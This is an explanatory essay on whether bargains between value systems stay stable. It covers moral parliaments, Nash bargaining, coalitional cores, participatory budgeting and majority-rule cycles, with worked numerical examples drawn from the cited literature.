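# Do bargains between value systems last? Coalitions, changing values and enforcement over long time horizons

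## What is a bargain between value systems, and what could undo it?

A bargain between value systems, or value bargain, is an agreement about how to use shared resources and make shared decisions, between parties who want different things and expect to keep wanting them. A value system is a consistent way of ranking outcomes. It can belong to a person or a group, or it can be a moral theory such as utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain. Some philosophers use the idea of a value bargain to study how a person should act when she cannot decide which moral theory is right, and others use it to study how people who will never agree about morality could share a future. Both groups use tools from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

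An agreement that suits everyone when they make it may not last a year, let alone the very long periods that some of these writers have in mind. Knowing why anyone wants such an agreement and how the parties would settle the terms helps explain how it might fail.

### When reflection does not settle the matter

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to avoid relying on a bargain when he asked what goal to give an AI system powerful enough to shape the whole future. He did not trust himself or any other programmer to write that goal down, so he proposed that the system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better, and had grown up together to be more like the people they hope to be. For example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated values, the ones he would hold after learning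 more and reflecting longer, favour B.

The extrapolated values of billions of people may disagree, so Yudkowsky's system acts only where they agree strongly. Strength depends on how firm and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a faint, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a firm, clear one held by 10%. Stopping something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Where wishes diverge, the system leaves options open, and if it can't find any common wish, it shuts down visibly and forces nothing. Yudkowsky had reasons to hope for agreement. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct, and he thought that goodwill adds up across people in a way that mutual hatreds do not. But he allowed that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and he had no answer for that case.

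Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future is likely to be, gives several reasons to expect that case. People today mostly agree that health and wealth are valuable, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and they may disagree about that. A life designed for the greatest pleasure, for example, might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Even two converts to the same version of utilitarianism could disagree about which experiences are best. The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. These are arguments rather than observations, since nobody has watched a population reflect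 for a thousand years, but they are enough to make relying on eventual agreement unwise.

Forethought's alternative is trade. Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each side would get nearly the best future it can imagine. Some goods also serve two views at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. The gains from trade are smaller when two parties want the same resources for narrow and incompatible uses. Two believers who each care only about the worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

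Partway through his own paper, Yudkowsky noticed that his rules for weighing agreement came close to a political compromise, and he moved them out of the system's starting design. He feared that such a bargain would be too hard to undo. Compromise, he argued, is itself a rule about rules, and people who have to compromise over how to abolish it will hardly ever succeed.

### From a parliament to a formula

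Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post on joint work with the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a moral parliament, which lets a person who is unsure which moral theory is true act on a compromise between theories. She imagines that each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it. The delegates bargain, then vote, and she does what the parliament decides. If she gives 90% to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the parliament mostly looks after her own interests. But the utilitarian delegates can give up their say on all other issues to win the one they care about most, so she might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

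A bloc with just over half the delegates could still win every vote. To prevent this, Bostrom proposes tricking the delegates into believing that a lottery decides the outcome, with each option's odds proportional to its votes. In fact, the most popular option always wins. He called the model a metaphor and admitted that it left many questions unanswered.

The largest gap is that Bostrom did not say how the delegates bargain or vote. Greaves pointed this out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* and proposed using a standard formula from economics. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) works the idea out in detail, and one of its cases shows what there is to gain from bargaining. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to local homeless people or to work that lowers the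 risk of human extinction. She divides her belief equally between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one person, and much more strongly favours giving the money to the work on extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless, and much more strongly favours not killing.

On a scale from −10 to 10, letting two die and funding the work on extinction scores 9 under both theories. If Jenny tosses a fair coin for each choice separately, the expected score is 0 under both. Nearly all the benefit comes from making each choice according to the theory that gives it more weight.

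### Dividing one unit

In a simple example of the formula, two camps, A and B, have to divide one unit of resources. A's payoff is the square root of its share, and B's payoff equals its share. If they fail to agree, both get zero.

The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the camps could bring about together, including those that leave part of the unit unused. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get without a bargain, here zero for each. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Every division that uses up the whole unit is Pareto optimal, even one that gives everything to B, so this criterion rules out waste but doesn't determine who should get what.

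The Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash, picks a single point: the feasible outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Baqaee (2011), in *Sharing a Risky Cake*, gives the version for a cake of fixed size, where the players look for the cut that makes one player's gain times the other's as large as possible. If A's share is x, that product is

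√x × (1 − x).

The product of the two payoffs peaks where its slope, (1 − x)/(2√x) − √x, equals zero. Multiplying through by 2√x gives 1 − x = 2x, so x = 1/3. A gets one third of the unit, for a payoff of about 0.58, and B gets two thirds, for a payoff of about 0.67. The product is about 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an equal split.

A gets less because A is easier to satisfy. Each additional slice of resources benefits A less than the one before, while B values every slice equally. If one hundredth of the unit moves from A to B, starting from an equal split, A loses about 1% of its payoff and B gains about 2%, so the product of their payoffs rises. Further transfers keep raising the product until A's share is down to one third, where another small transfer would lower A's payoff by the same percentage that it raised B's.

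The same result shows up as a difference in nerve. A would swap a coin toss for the whole unit for a certain quarter of it, since the square root of a quarter is a half. B would want a certain half. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, models players who each choose how tough to be, knowing that more toughness always brings more risk of a breakdown, and the player who dislikes risk more ends up with the smaller share. (This holds for splitting something safe. Where the deal itself could leave a party worse off than no deal, a cautious party may be able to demand better terms.)

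The scale of A's payoffs does not affect the split. If they all double, the product doubles for every possible division, so the same division is still best. Greaves points to this property, which is convenient for moral theories because they have no obvious common unit. But it also means the formula cannot account for the outcome mattering more to A than to B, so the one third is a prediction or a convention about bargaining and should not be read as a judgement of need.

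Parties need not count equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each party's gain to the power of its weight, which in their setting is the probability that the person gives to the theory, and then multiply as before:

(A's gain)^w × (B's gain)^(1 − w).

Splitting a theory into two identical copies and dividing its weight between them doesn't change the answer, so a party gains nothing by registering twice. In the example, with weight w, A gets w/(2 − w) of the unit. This is one third when the weights are equal, and half only when A has twice B's weight.

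The disagreement point can matter just as much. If B could secure a payoff of a quarter on its own while A would still get nothing, the formula would give A a quarter of the unit and B three quarters. If failure to agree meant a coin toss for everything, giving each camp an average payoff of one half, A's share would rise to about 37%. What happens without a deal is a factual question for camps of people, though often a hard one, but there may be no such fact for moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that someone has to choose the disagreement point, and they list several candidates: the worst available option by each theory's standards, a lottery in which each theory's top-ranked option is chosen with that theory's probability, or doing nothing. They find no decisive reason to prefer one.

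They also doubt the approach as a whole. They tentatively prefer a rival on which the person puts the theories on a common scale and picks the option with the highest average moral value. Jenny's case is part of the reason. The formula yields the good compromise if she treats her two choices as one package, but two coin tosses if she takes them one at a time. Any way of grouping her decisions looks arbitrary, short of putting every decision of her life into a single package. The formula also ranks staking an entire charity budget on a weighted coin toss equally with dividing the budget in the same proportions, but people who like to split their donations don't see the two as equivalent.

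These are good objections to bargaining as a guide for one uncertain person. They have less force among separate people with their own resources, who are unlikely to give up those resources on the basis of a weighted average. The point about packages still applies, because parties who settle one issue at a time can lose most of the benefits of a bargain.

### Four ways to fail

Unlike theories in one person's head, groups of people who hold different values can abandon a bargain, and so can institutions or AI systems that act for them.

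The simplest way for a bargain to fail is for a group to leave it. A and B have no reason to leave, since each would fall back to zero. With three or more camps, some may be able to pool their shares and do better without the rest. Game theorists define the core as the set of outcomes in which no group can do this. A bargain that maximises the product of gains can still fall outside the core, because those gains are measured against a complete breakdown, not against what two camps out of three could achieve together.

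A group can also stay and take control of the whole, which gives it everyone else's share as well as the share it could have left with. Yudkowsky thought it a real possibility that 80% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would vote to strip the other 20% of their say. He refused to rule this out with a built-in bill of rights, because he thought programmers who did so would be imposing their own morality on everybody. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and switch the system off. Forethought describes a milder version in which a majority bans things that it cares little about but a minority prizes. A majority that looked ahead to later votes might or might not use such power. Bostrom's delegates hold back only because they misunderstand how votes are counted, and real delegates would eventually find out.

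Even if nobody breaks the bargain, the parties' values may change. A gets one third because its payoff is the square root of its share. Forethought expects people with advanced technology to alter their minds and take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities, so people who began with similar values could move far apart. Wealth alone might be enough to change what A values. Someone whose first wants are easy to meet may, once very rich, care about each further unit as much as the last. A would then resemble B, and the same formula would give a different split, but it doesn't determine whether the old agreement should stand.

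A bargain can also fail because of its enforcer, the person, institution or AI system whose job is to make the parties keep their word. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible and so remove the mistrust that prevents many deals today. But those contracts would still depend on an enforcer, which can lose the power to act, misread the terms, or favour one of the camps. Yudkowsky worried about the people behind the AI, and his rule was that programmers may shut down a running system but must never steer it.

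Threats further complicate enforcement. Forethought imagines Alice, who cares nothing for animals, threatening to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who cares a lot, hands over his resources. An enforcer that upholds every signed agreement would also uphold one that Bob signed under this threat. A legal system could try to forbid such threats, but Forethought finds it far from obvious that all the parties would accept an effective one, or that it would be stable if they did.

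## Can some of the parties do better by leaving with their own share?

Camps A and B stay in their bargain because each would get nothing outside it. Suppose instead that each camp owns half of the unit and can leave with it. Half a unit is worth about 0.71 to A, and the same bargain gives A only 0.58, so A leaves. B then gets a half instead of two thirds.

With three or more parties, some of them can also leave as a group. A group is a blocking coalition if it could make all its members better off on its own than they are under the bargain. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no group can block. A single party counts as a group, so every outcome in the core gives each party at least as much as it could get alone. The full set of parties also counts as a group, so no feasible change to a core outcome would make everyone better off.

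Sometimes the core is empty, which means that any agreement the parties reach, including one that replaces an earlier agreement, gives some group a reason to leave.

### What the others do next

If two of the three countries around a lake leave a treaty against pollution, the quality of their water still depends on what the third does. Any estimate of what a group would gain by leaving therefore depends on an assumption about how the others would respond.

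*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) lists the assumptions that game theorists have made about how the outsiders respond when a group leaves. In the oldest, the outsiders do whatever hurts the leavers most. In others, they break up and each acts alone, stay together as one bloc, or play the same game again among themselves. A group that expects a harsh response can count on less outside the bargain, so it has less reason to leave. The core is therefore largest when every group expects the worst.

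That makes the worst-case core a weak test. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, study software agents that can make binding agreements. They point out that a bargain may pass this test merely because leavers fear responses that no sensible outsider would choose. In their stricter version, leavers need to worry only about responses that leave the outsiders no worse off than they were under the bargain. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, give a condition that guarantees a non-empty core when parties expect no response and judge a departure by its immediate result. That assumption may suit a sudden breach, but if a bargain is meant to last for centuries, the others have plenty of time to respond.

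Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each group assign probabilities to the ways the outsiders might organise themselves. They ask whether an equal split is in the core when the parties are all alike and produce most by all working together. In some of these games a group benefits when outsiders join forces, just as a country that leaves the lake treaty benefits if the other two keep it going. An equal split among three can then fail, so the proof assumes that each party thinks the other two are sufficiently unlikely to carry on together. For larger numbers, the proof also assumes that each additional party lowers what a group expects to get outside, by at least a quarter when a fourth party joins and at least a fifth when a fifth does. The justification is that many outsiders would find it hard to coordinate.

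In the model, these beliefs don't have to be true. If a bargain holds only because each party wrongly thinks the others would stop cooperating if it left, the bargain will be at risk as soon as one party leaves and the others keep cooperating.

### Two parties that do better without the third

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies these ideas to bargains between parties in parts of the universe too far apart to interact. They may still cooperate, because each takes its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Nobody can enforce an agreement, and any group can decide to compromise among its own members and ignore the rest.

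Treutlein assumes additive separability, which means a party's total payoff is the sum of what each party's actions contribute to it. In one of his examples, three parties have the options below. Each triple lists what an action contributes to the payoffs of parties 1, 2 and 3.

| | Selfish option | Pair option | General option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
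| Party 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Party 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

If everyone is selfish, each party gets 3. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution has parties 1 and 2 put a third of their effort into the pair option and two thirds into the general option, while party 3 keeps serving itself. The payoffs are (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), so all three gain. But parties 1 and 2 can block this solution by both putting all their effort into the pair option, which gives them 5 each. Party 3 can't stop them, because none of its actions can lower their payoffs.

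The formula favours party 3 because the others can help it a lot while giving up little. When party 1 moves all its effort from the pair option to the general one, it and party 2 each lose half a point, while party 3 gains two points. Party 3 does nothing for the others in return, but this affects the calculation only by limiting the feasible set. Treutlein notes that another standard formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, also gives party 3 the largest gain. That solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

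This example has a stable outcome. If parties 1 and 2 choose the pair option and party 3 is selfish, the payoffs are (5, 5, 3), and no group can improve on that for all its members. Party 3 gets exactly what it would have gotten with no bargain. Someone might well find this unfair, but a fairer bargain would have to hold even though parties 1 and 2 don't need party 3.

### When every agreement has a group that would leave

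In a second example, party 3 benefits from the selfish projects of the other two. It has one useful action, which gives it 5.

| | Selfish option | Pair option | General option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Party 2 | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Party 3 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Under selfish play, parties 1, 2 and 3 get 5, 5 and 15 respectively. If parties 1 and 2 both choose the general option, all three do better, getting 6, 6 and 17. This is also the Nash bargaining solution when selfish play is the disagreement point. But parties 1 and 2 can get 8 each from the pair option, which leaves party 3 with only 5.

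Suppose each group expects outsiders to go back to selfish play if it leaves. Party 3 then expects 15 on its own and won't accept less, which leaves at most about 12.7 for parties 1 and 2 to share. Each of them can get 5 alone and won't accept less, so neither can get more than about 7.7. Both would rather leave together and get 8 each. No agreement satisfies every group, so the core is empty.

The problem is party 3's expectation that parties 1 and 2 would go back to selfish play if it left. It has little reason to expect this, because those two gain from working together whether or not it takes part. The approach of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos shows how much this belief matters. If party 3 thinks the other two would play selfishly with probability p and otherwise choose the pair option, it expects 5 + 10p from leaving. As long as parties 1 and 2 each still expect 5 from leaving alone, the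 core is non-empty whenever p is at most three eighths. At that limit, the stable payoffs are (8.75, 5, 8.75) or (5, 8.75, 8.75), so either party 1 or party 2 gains nothing over leaving alone.

Treutlein fixes the problem by changing what the leavers assume about the parties they leave behind. Those parties may form any groups and settle on any compromise that is Pareto optimal for their group, but they may not choose an action just to do harm. The leavers must prepare for the least helpful of these compromises. Using a 1967 result by the economist Herbert Scarf, Treutlein proves that under this assumption the core is never empty, provided payoffs are additively separable. In the second example, party 3 can now count on only 5 if it leaves, and (8, 8, 5) is stable.

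The theorem guarantees that a stable bargain exists, but it doesn't show how the parties would find it or that party 3 would have any reason to welcome it. Allowing threats would make the core at least as large, since a threatened group has less to gain by leaving, but few people would want stability that depends on threats.

### Starting from a different point

Treutlein also suggests a disagreement point intended to make the bargaining solution stable without threats. At this point, each party's payoff is the most it could get for itself if every other party made the least helpful choice that is part of some Pareto optimal compromise.

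In the first example, each party's selfish option produces nothing for the others, so each party can count only on the 3 it produces for itself. The new disagreement point is therefore (3, 3, 3), the same as the old one. The Nash solution is also the same, and parties 1 and 2 still block it.

In the second example, the pair option gives party 3 nothing, so party 3 can count only on its own 5. The disagreement point moves from (5, 5, 15) to (5, 5, 5). Parties 1 and 2 now divide their effort equally between the pair option and the general option, for payoffs of (7, 7, 11). Parties 1 and 2 each get 7 instead of the earlier 6, but they can still get 8 each by leaving.

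So the proposal does not ensure stability when the parties use the Nash solution. A disagreement point is what each party gets alone, and in both examples the instability comes from two parties acting together. The new point does have one advantage over selfish play, since every outcome in the core gives each party at least that much. Treutlein also observes that if the disagreement point is in the core, the Nash solution will be too, but the parties would then have to find a stable outcome before they could start bargaining.

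### A shared budget with fixed shares

The results are better when the parties hold shares of a common budget. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) studies cities that let residents decide how to spend public money. The projects are public goods, so a park benefits everyone who likes parks, whoever paid for it. A group that makes up 30% of the residents may leave with 30% of the budget and spend it as it likes. A spending plan is in the core if no group could use its share to make all its members better off than under the plan.

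This rules out giving everything to a bare majority. If 51 people want one project and 49 want another, a vote could give the first project all the money, but the 49 would do better with 49% of it. A plan in the core funds the two projects in proportion to their support. A plan in the core may also fund a project that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half the residents get 0.6 from one project, the other half get 0.6 from a different one, and everyone gets 0.4 from a third. Dividing the money equally between the two favourites gives everyone 0.3, so they would all prefer to spend it on the third.

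The economist Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that such a plan always exists under fairly mild conditions. His proof uses the Lindahl equilibrium of an imaginary market, where each party has its share of the budget to spend and faces its own prices for the same public goods. At the equilibrium prices, all the parties choose the same spending plan, and their combined payments for each project cover its cost.

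No group would leave, because it couldn't pay for any plan that all its members preferred. If any member could afford such a plan at their own prices, they would already have chosen it, so it must cost each of them more than their share. At the members' prices, the plan therefore costs more than the group's combined shares. Outsiders' prices are zero or positive, so the members' prices for a project add up to no more than its real cost. The plan's real cost is therefore also more than the group's combined shares.

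These prices may be hard to find, but in one important case the Lindahl equilibrium can be found without them. Suppose each party's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the individual projects, each extra unit spent on a given project adds the same amount to that party's payoff, and no project has negative value for any party. Fain and colleagues show that the Lindahl equilibrium is then the plan that maximises the product of the parties' payoffs. This is the Nash solution with zero spending as the disagreement point.

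Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, give a short proof for a more general rule, and the simple case goes as follows. Let there be n parties and a budget of n units, so that each party's share is one unit. Write U_i(x) for party i's payoff from plan x, and u_ij for what it gets from each unit spent on project j. If x is the Nash solution, then for every project j,

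the sum over all parties of u_ij / U_i(x) is at most 1.

Each term is the proportional rise in a party's payoff from one more unit of spending on the project. The sum must be the same for every funded project and no higher for any unfunded one, because otherwise moving a little money between projects would raise the product. If we multiply each project's sum by the amount spent on it and add up the results, each party contributes U_i(x) / U_i(x) = 1, so the total is n. Total spending is also n, so the common value is 1.

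Now let a group of s parties leave with s units and spend them on plan y. Each unit adds at most 1 to the sum, so

the sum over all parties of U_i(y) / U_i(x) is at most s.

If every member of the group preferred y, each of their s ratios would be greater than 1, so those ratios would add up to more than s. None of the outsiders' ratios is negative, so the total would also be more than s. So no such plan exists, and the Nash solution is in the core.

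This protects minorities, as *Funding Public Projects* (2020) points out. If 10% of the parties care only about a certain set of projects, at least 10% of the budget goes to that set. Parties can also hold unequal shares. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) uses a version of the product that weights each party's payoff by its share, much as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight moral theories by their probability.

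The payoffs in Treutlein's first example are also additive and never negative, but parties 1 and 2 block the Nash solution. They still block it if gains are measured from zero, because the solution is then (4, 4, 7) and they can get 5 each by leaving. Unlike money, which buys the same things whoever spends it, the parties' abilities differ, and parties 1 and 2 are much better than party 3 at producing benefits. They are two thirds of the parties, but if they leave, they take more than two thirds of what all three can achieve. A proportional share keeps a group in the bargain only if it is roughly what the group could take away.

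Fain and colleagues took votes from seven elections on an online platform for participatory budgeting, computed plans very close to the core, and compared them with a simple rule that funds projects in order of votes per dollar. After rounding to whole projects, the two methods chose the same projects in almost every case. In Boston, where more than 2,000 people voted on ten projects with a million-dollar budget, the lists were identical. One explanation the researchers consider is that the voters' tastes were close to independent of each other. They also point out that the two methods give different results when a sizeable minority wants completely different things from the majority. Value bargains are meant for that situation, so the agreement in these elections gives little reassurance about them.

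### Harm, satiation and projects that can't grow

The proof fails if a party's project harms someone else. Suppose three parties each have one unit of money. Parties 1 and 2 each get a payoff of 1 for every unit spent on a dam, and party 3 gets 1 for every unit spent on a nature reserve. If the dam does no damage, the Nash solution is to spend two units on the dam and one on the reserve. The payoffs are then (2, 2, 1), and nobody wants to leave.

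But suppose each unit spent on the dam also floods land that party 3 cares about, which costs it 1. The Nash solution now spends one unit on the dam and two on the reserve, for payoffs of (1, 1, 1). Parties 1 and 2 can leave with their two units, spend both on the dam and get 2 each. Their ratios in the proof are then both 2, for a total of 4, which should be impossible for a group of two. But party 3's ratio is −2, because its payoff falls from 1 to −2 if only the leavers' dam is built. The three ratios therefore add up to 2, as the proof requires, even though parties 1 and 2 both gain by leaving.

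The same thing happens in the imaginary market. At the Nash solution, parties 1 and 2 each pay the full cost of the dam, and the second payment goes to party 3 as compensation. Once parties 1 and 2 leave, they don't have to compensate anyone, and the same money builds twice as much dam. Even if party 3 spends its own unit on the reserve, it ends up with −1, which is worse than if nobody had spent anything. In the same way, party 3 loses 10 in Treutlein's second example when the others start to work together.

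The proof also assumes that every unit of spending on a project is worth the same to a party. Camp A doesn't fit this assumption, because its payoff is the square root of its share. Fain and colleagues describe a general version of this problem. Groups of equal size should get equal amounts if each wants only its own project, but the Nash solution gives less to groups whose returns fall off faster. A therefore gets a third instead of its proportional half, so it leaves. The Lindahl equilibrium would give each camp half, which would prevent A from leaving but lower the product of the two payoffs.

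When projects can use only so much money, some parties can do better by leaving the Nash solution with their own share. Kroer and Peters give the example of charities with limited room for more funding, and Goel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small case. Three parties have one unit each to spend, and no project can take more than one unit. Parties 1 and 2 both like one project, and each also likes one that nobody else does. Party 3 has two projects that only it likes. The Nash solution fully funds the shared project and one of party 3's, then divides the last unit equally among the other three projects, so each party gets 4/3 units of spending on projects it likes. But parties 1 and 2 could use their own two units to fund the shared project fully and each of their separate projects by half, which would give them 1.5 each. In effect, the Nash solution penalises them for liking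 the same project. Goel and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to fully funded projects that many parties like, and Kroer and Peters show how to compute a Lindahl equilibrium efficiently when there are caps.

Many decisions, such as whether to build a particular machine, are all-or-nothing. When each party either approves or disapproves of each project, and every project must get all its funding or none, nobody knows whether the core can ever be empty. Goel and colleagues report recent proofs that it is never empty with at most eight funded projects, at most fifteen candidate projects, or at most seven kinds of voter. They add a computer-assisted proof for eight voters with equal weight.

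### Moral views that do not fit

Treutlein's theorem relies on additive separability, which some moral views violate. A total utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing across everyone, can count each party's contribution separately, but an average utilitarian can't. For example, creating a million people with a wellbeing of 6 each raises the average if everyone else is at 5 and lowers it if everyone else is at 7. The value of what a coalition member does then depends on what parties outside the coalition do. Treutlein leaves open what happens to his result when some parties hold such views.

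Views that want a practice banned everywhere need more care, because only some of them have additive payoffs. Someone who thinks that every instance of factory farming is bad, and that two are twice as bad as one, has additive payoffs. Treutlein's theorem then guarantees a stable bargain, but the proof for shared budgets no longer applies, because other parties' spending can now do harm. Payoffs aren't additive for someone who cares only about whether the practice has ended altogether. If nine of ten parties have given it up, the tenth party's decision determines the whole payoff. If two are holding out, neither can achieve anything by stopping alone.

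Neither kind of view gains much from leaving. Forethought's proposal to give one side the Milky Way and the other the remaining galaxies works for parties who mostly care about what happens in their own territory. A party that wants a practice to end everywhere would, by leaving, give up its influence over the places where the practice will continue, so it may stay in almost any bargain that offers it some restraint from others. It is less clear whether the others have a reason to offer any.

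### Paying others to hold back

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) gives a different account of how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is right. It treats each theory as if it owned a share of her resources equal to the probability she gives it, and could spend that share as it liked or make contracts with the other theories. If she is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours future generations, and the theories disagree about nothing else, then on this account she should divide her donations 60 to 40.

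The Nash solution may give a different answer. Lloyd supposes that the health theory's payoff is the square root of its share of the money, like camp A's, and that the other theory's payoff is proportional to its share. If failure to agree means a lottery that health has a 60 percent chance of winning, the Nash solution gives health only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money for being risk-averse. Dividing the money by ownership also removes the motive that made camp A leave, since each theory already has the share it could leave with.

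Lloyd's theories also care about how the others spend their money, which gives them something to trade. In one of his cases, two theories have 50 units each. Each has a favourite project worth 10 per unit to itself and −10 to the other, and a third project is worth 9 per unit to both. If each funds its favourite, both end up with 0. If they sign a contract to put everything into the third project, both get 900. Whether the contract holds depends on what each party expects to happen after a breach. A theory that went back to its favourite while the other kept to the contract would get 950 and leave the other with −50, but if the other then did the same, both would be back at 0.

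The same kind of contract can help with the dam. Suppose a wind farm would give parties 1 and 2 each 0.8 for every unit spent on it and harm nobody. If they spend their two units on it, they get 1.6 each, less than the 2 they would get from the dam. Party 3 can make up the difference by adding half a unit of its own. It keeps half a unit for the reserve, and the payoffs are (2, 2, 0.5). Parties 1 and 2 do as well as they would by leaving, party 3 avoids the flood, and no group can do better for all its members.

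Lloyd's rule can select contracts that are not stable in this way. It considers outcomes that are Pareto optimal and give each theory at least what it would get with no contract, then picks the one whose lowest ranking by any theory is as high as possible. These conditions cover each theory alone and all of them together, but when there are three or more, they don't prevent two from doing better as a pair, as parties 1 and 2 do in both of Treutlein's examples.

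The contract over the dam also assumes that parties 1 and 2 have the right to flood the land. If party 3 had the right to stop them, parties 1 and 2 would build the wind farm with their own money, party 3 would spend its whole unit on the reserve, and the payoffs would be (1.6, 1.6, 1). Each arrangement is stable given the rights it starts from. Dividing resources in proportion to people or probability doesn't determine who has to pay whom when one party's projects harm another. Parties who expect to be paid for holding back may even take up a harmful project to get the payment, and their offer to drop it is then hard to tell from a threat.

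## Can a majority overturn the bargain, and will it if it looks ahead?

Two of three equal camps can take two thirds of a shared budget if they leave, but all of it if they stay and the camps decide everything by majority vote. So a majority that stays may overturn even a bargain that gives every group at least what it could get by leaving.

Suppose camps A, B and C have one vote each and must divide one unit of resources. This time each camp's payoff is simply its share. Any two camps can pass any division they like, so a division is in the core only if every pair already gets at least 1 between them. Otherwise the pair would vote itself more. If the shares are a, b and c, this means

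a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.

Adding the three conditions counts each share twice, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, and the shares would have to total at least 1.5. The camps have only 1 to divide, so the core is empty. Whatever division they choose, two camps can vote for another that gives them both more.

### Votes that go round in circles

Starting from an equal split, three votes can bring the camps back to where they began.

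| | A | B | C | Camps in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| First vote | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A and B |
| Second vote | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | A and C |
| Third vote | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | B and C |

After the first vote, C has nothing, so it offers A a better deal than A has with B. After the second vote, B has nothing and C would prefer a third to its 0.3. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, observes that many political scientists thought this made majority rule weak, because a society without a stable outcome might keep changing forever.

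A series of majority votes can also leave every camp worse off. Suppose the camps start with a third of the unit each and may leave part of it unused. Three proposals then pass in turn, each by two votes to one. A and B vote for 0.4 each and nothing for C. A and C replace this with 0.5 for A, 0.05 for C and nothing for B, wasting the rest. B and C then replace that with 0.1 for each of the three camps.

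The same problem arises when the camps are choosing policies instead of dividing a resource. Policies can be placed on a map, with the number of new lives to create on one axis and the amount of wilderness to leave alone on the other. Each camp has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. With only one issue, the favourites would lie along a line and the middle one would be unbeatable, because the middle camp and the camp on one side would oppose any move towards the other side.

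With two issues, the three favourites usually form a triangle. No policy can lie on all three sides, so every policy is off at least one of them. Moving the policy to the nearest point on that side brings it closer to the favourites at both ends, and those two camps outvote the third.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if camps prefer policies closer to their ideal and no policy is unbeatable, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. A camp that controls which proposals come up, and in what order, could then get any policy it wanted, provided the others always voted for the immediate improvement. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to many other kinds of preference, for which votes can lead between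 almost any two policies.

These theorems are about what can happen. Reaching an extreme policy takes a long, carefully planned series of proposals, and votes move policy towards the middle of the voters' favourite policies much more easily than away from it. Without a planner, outcomes would probably stay in a central region, but that region is large if three camps want very different things.

### Raising the threshold

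One remedy is to require more than a bare majority to change the bargain. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how much more. Suppose there are n voters and it takes d votes to replace one option with another. An option is a d-majority equilibrium if no alternative has d voters who prefer it. Greenberg assumes that the options form a continuous range with fixed limits, and that voters who like two options equally well like any mixture of them at least as much. If the options vary along m independent dimensions, such an equilibrium is certain to exist if and only if

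d > n × m/(m + 1).

With one issue, any share of the votes over half is enough. With two, it takes more than two thirds, and with nine, more than 90%. A bargain meant to cover most of what its parties care about could easily involve a hundred issues, which would raise the threshold above 99%.

Dividing one unit among three camps counts as two issues, because the third share follows from the other two. Changing the division must then require more than two of the three votes, so all three camps have to agree. With ten equal camps, nine shares are independent, so the threshold must be above 90%, and again every camp has a veto.

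Greenberg's condition guarantees that at least one option is unbeatable, but votes between other options may still cycle. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, point out that cycles can occur under any threshold short of unanimity unless preferences are restricted in some way. Suppose ten camps rank ten plans in the same circular order, but each camp starts from a different plan. Nine camps then prefer plan 1 to plan 2, nine prefer plan 2 to plan 3, and so on until nine prefer plan 10 to plan 1.

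Caplin and Nalebuff show that a 64% threshold is enough to prevent cycles if people's attitudes are similar enough. For this result to hold, each person must, in the simplest case, have a favourite policy and prefer policies closer to it. The population's favourites must also be spread over the range of policies without gaps or separate clusters.

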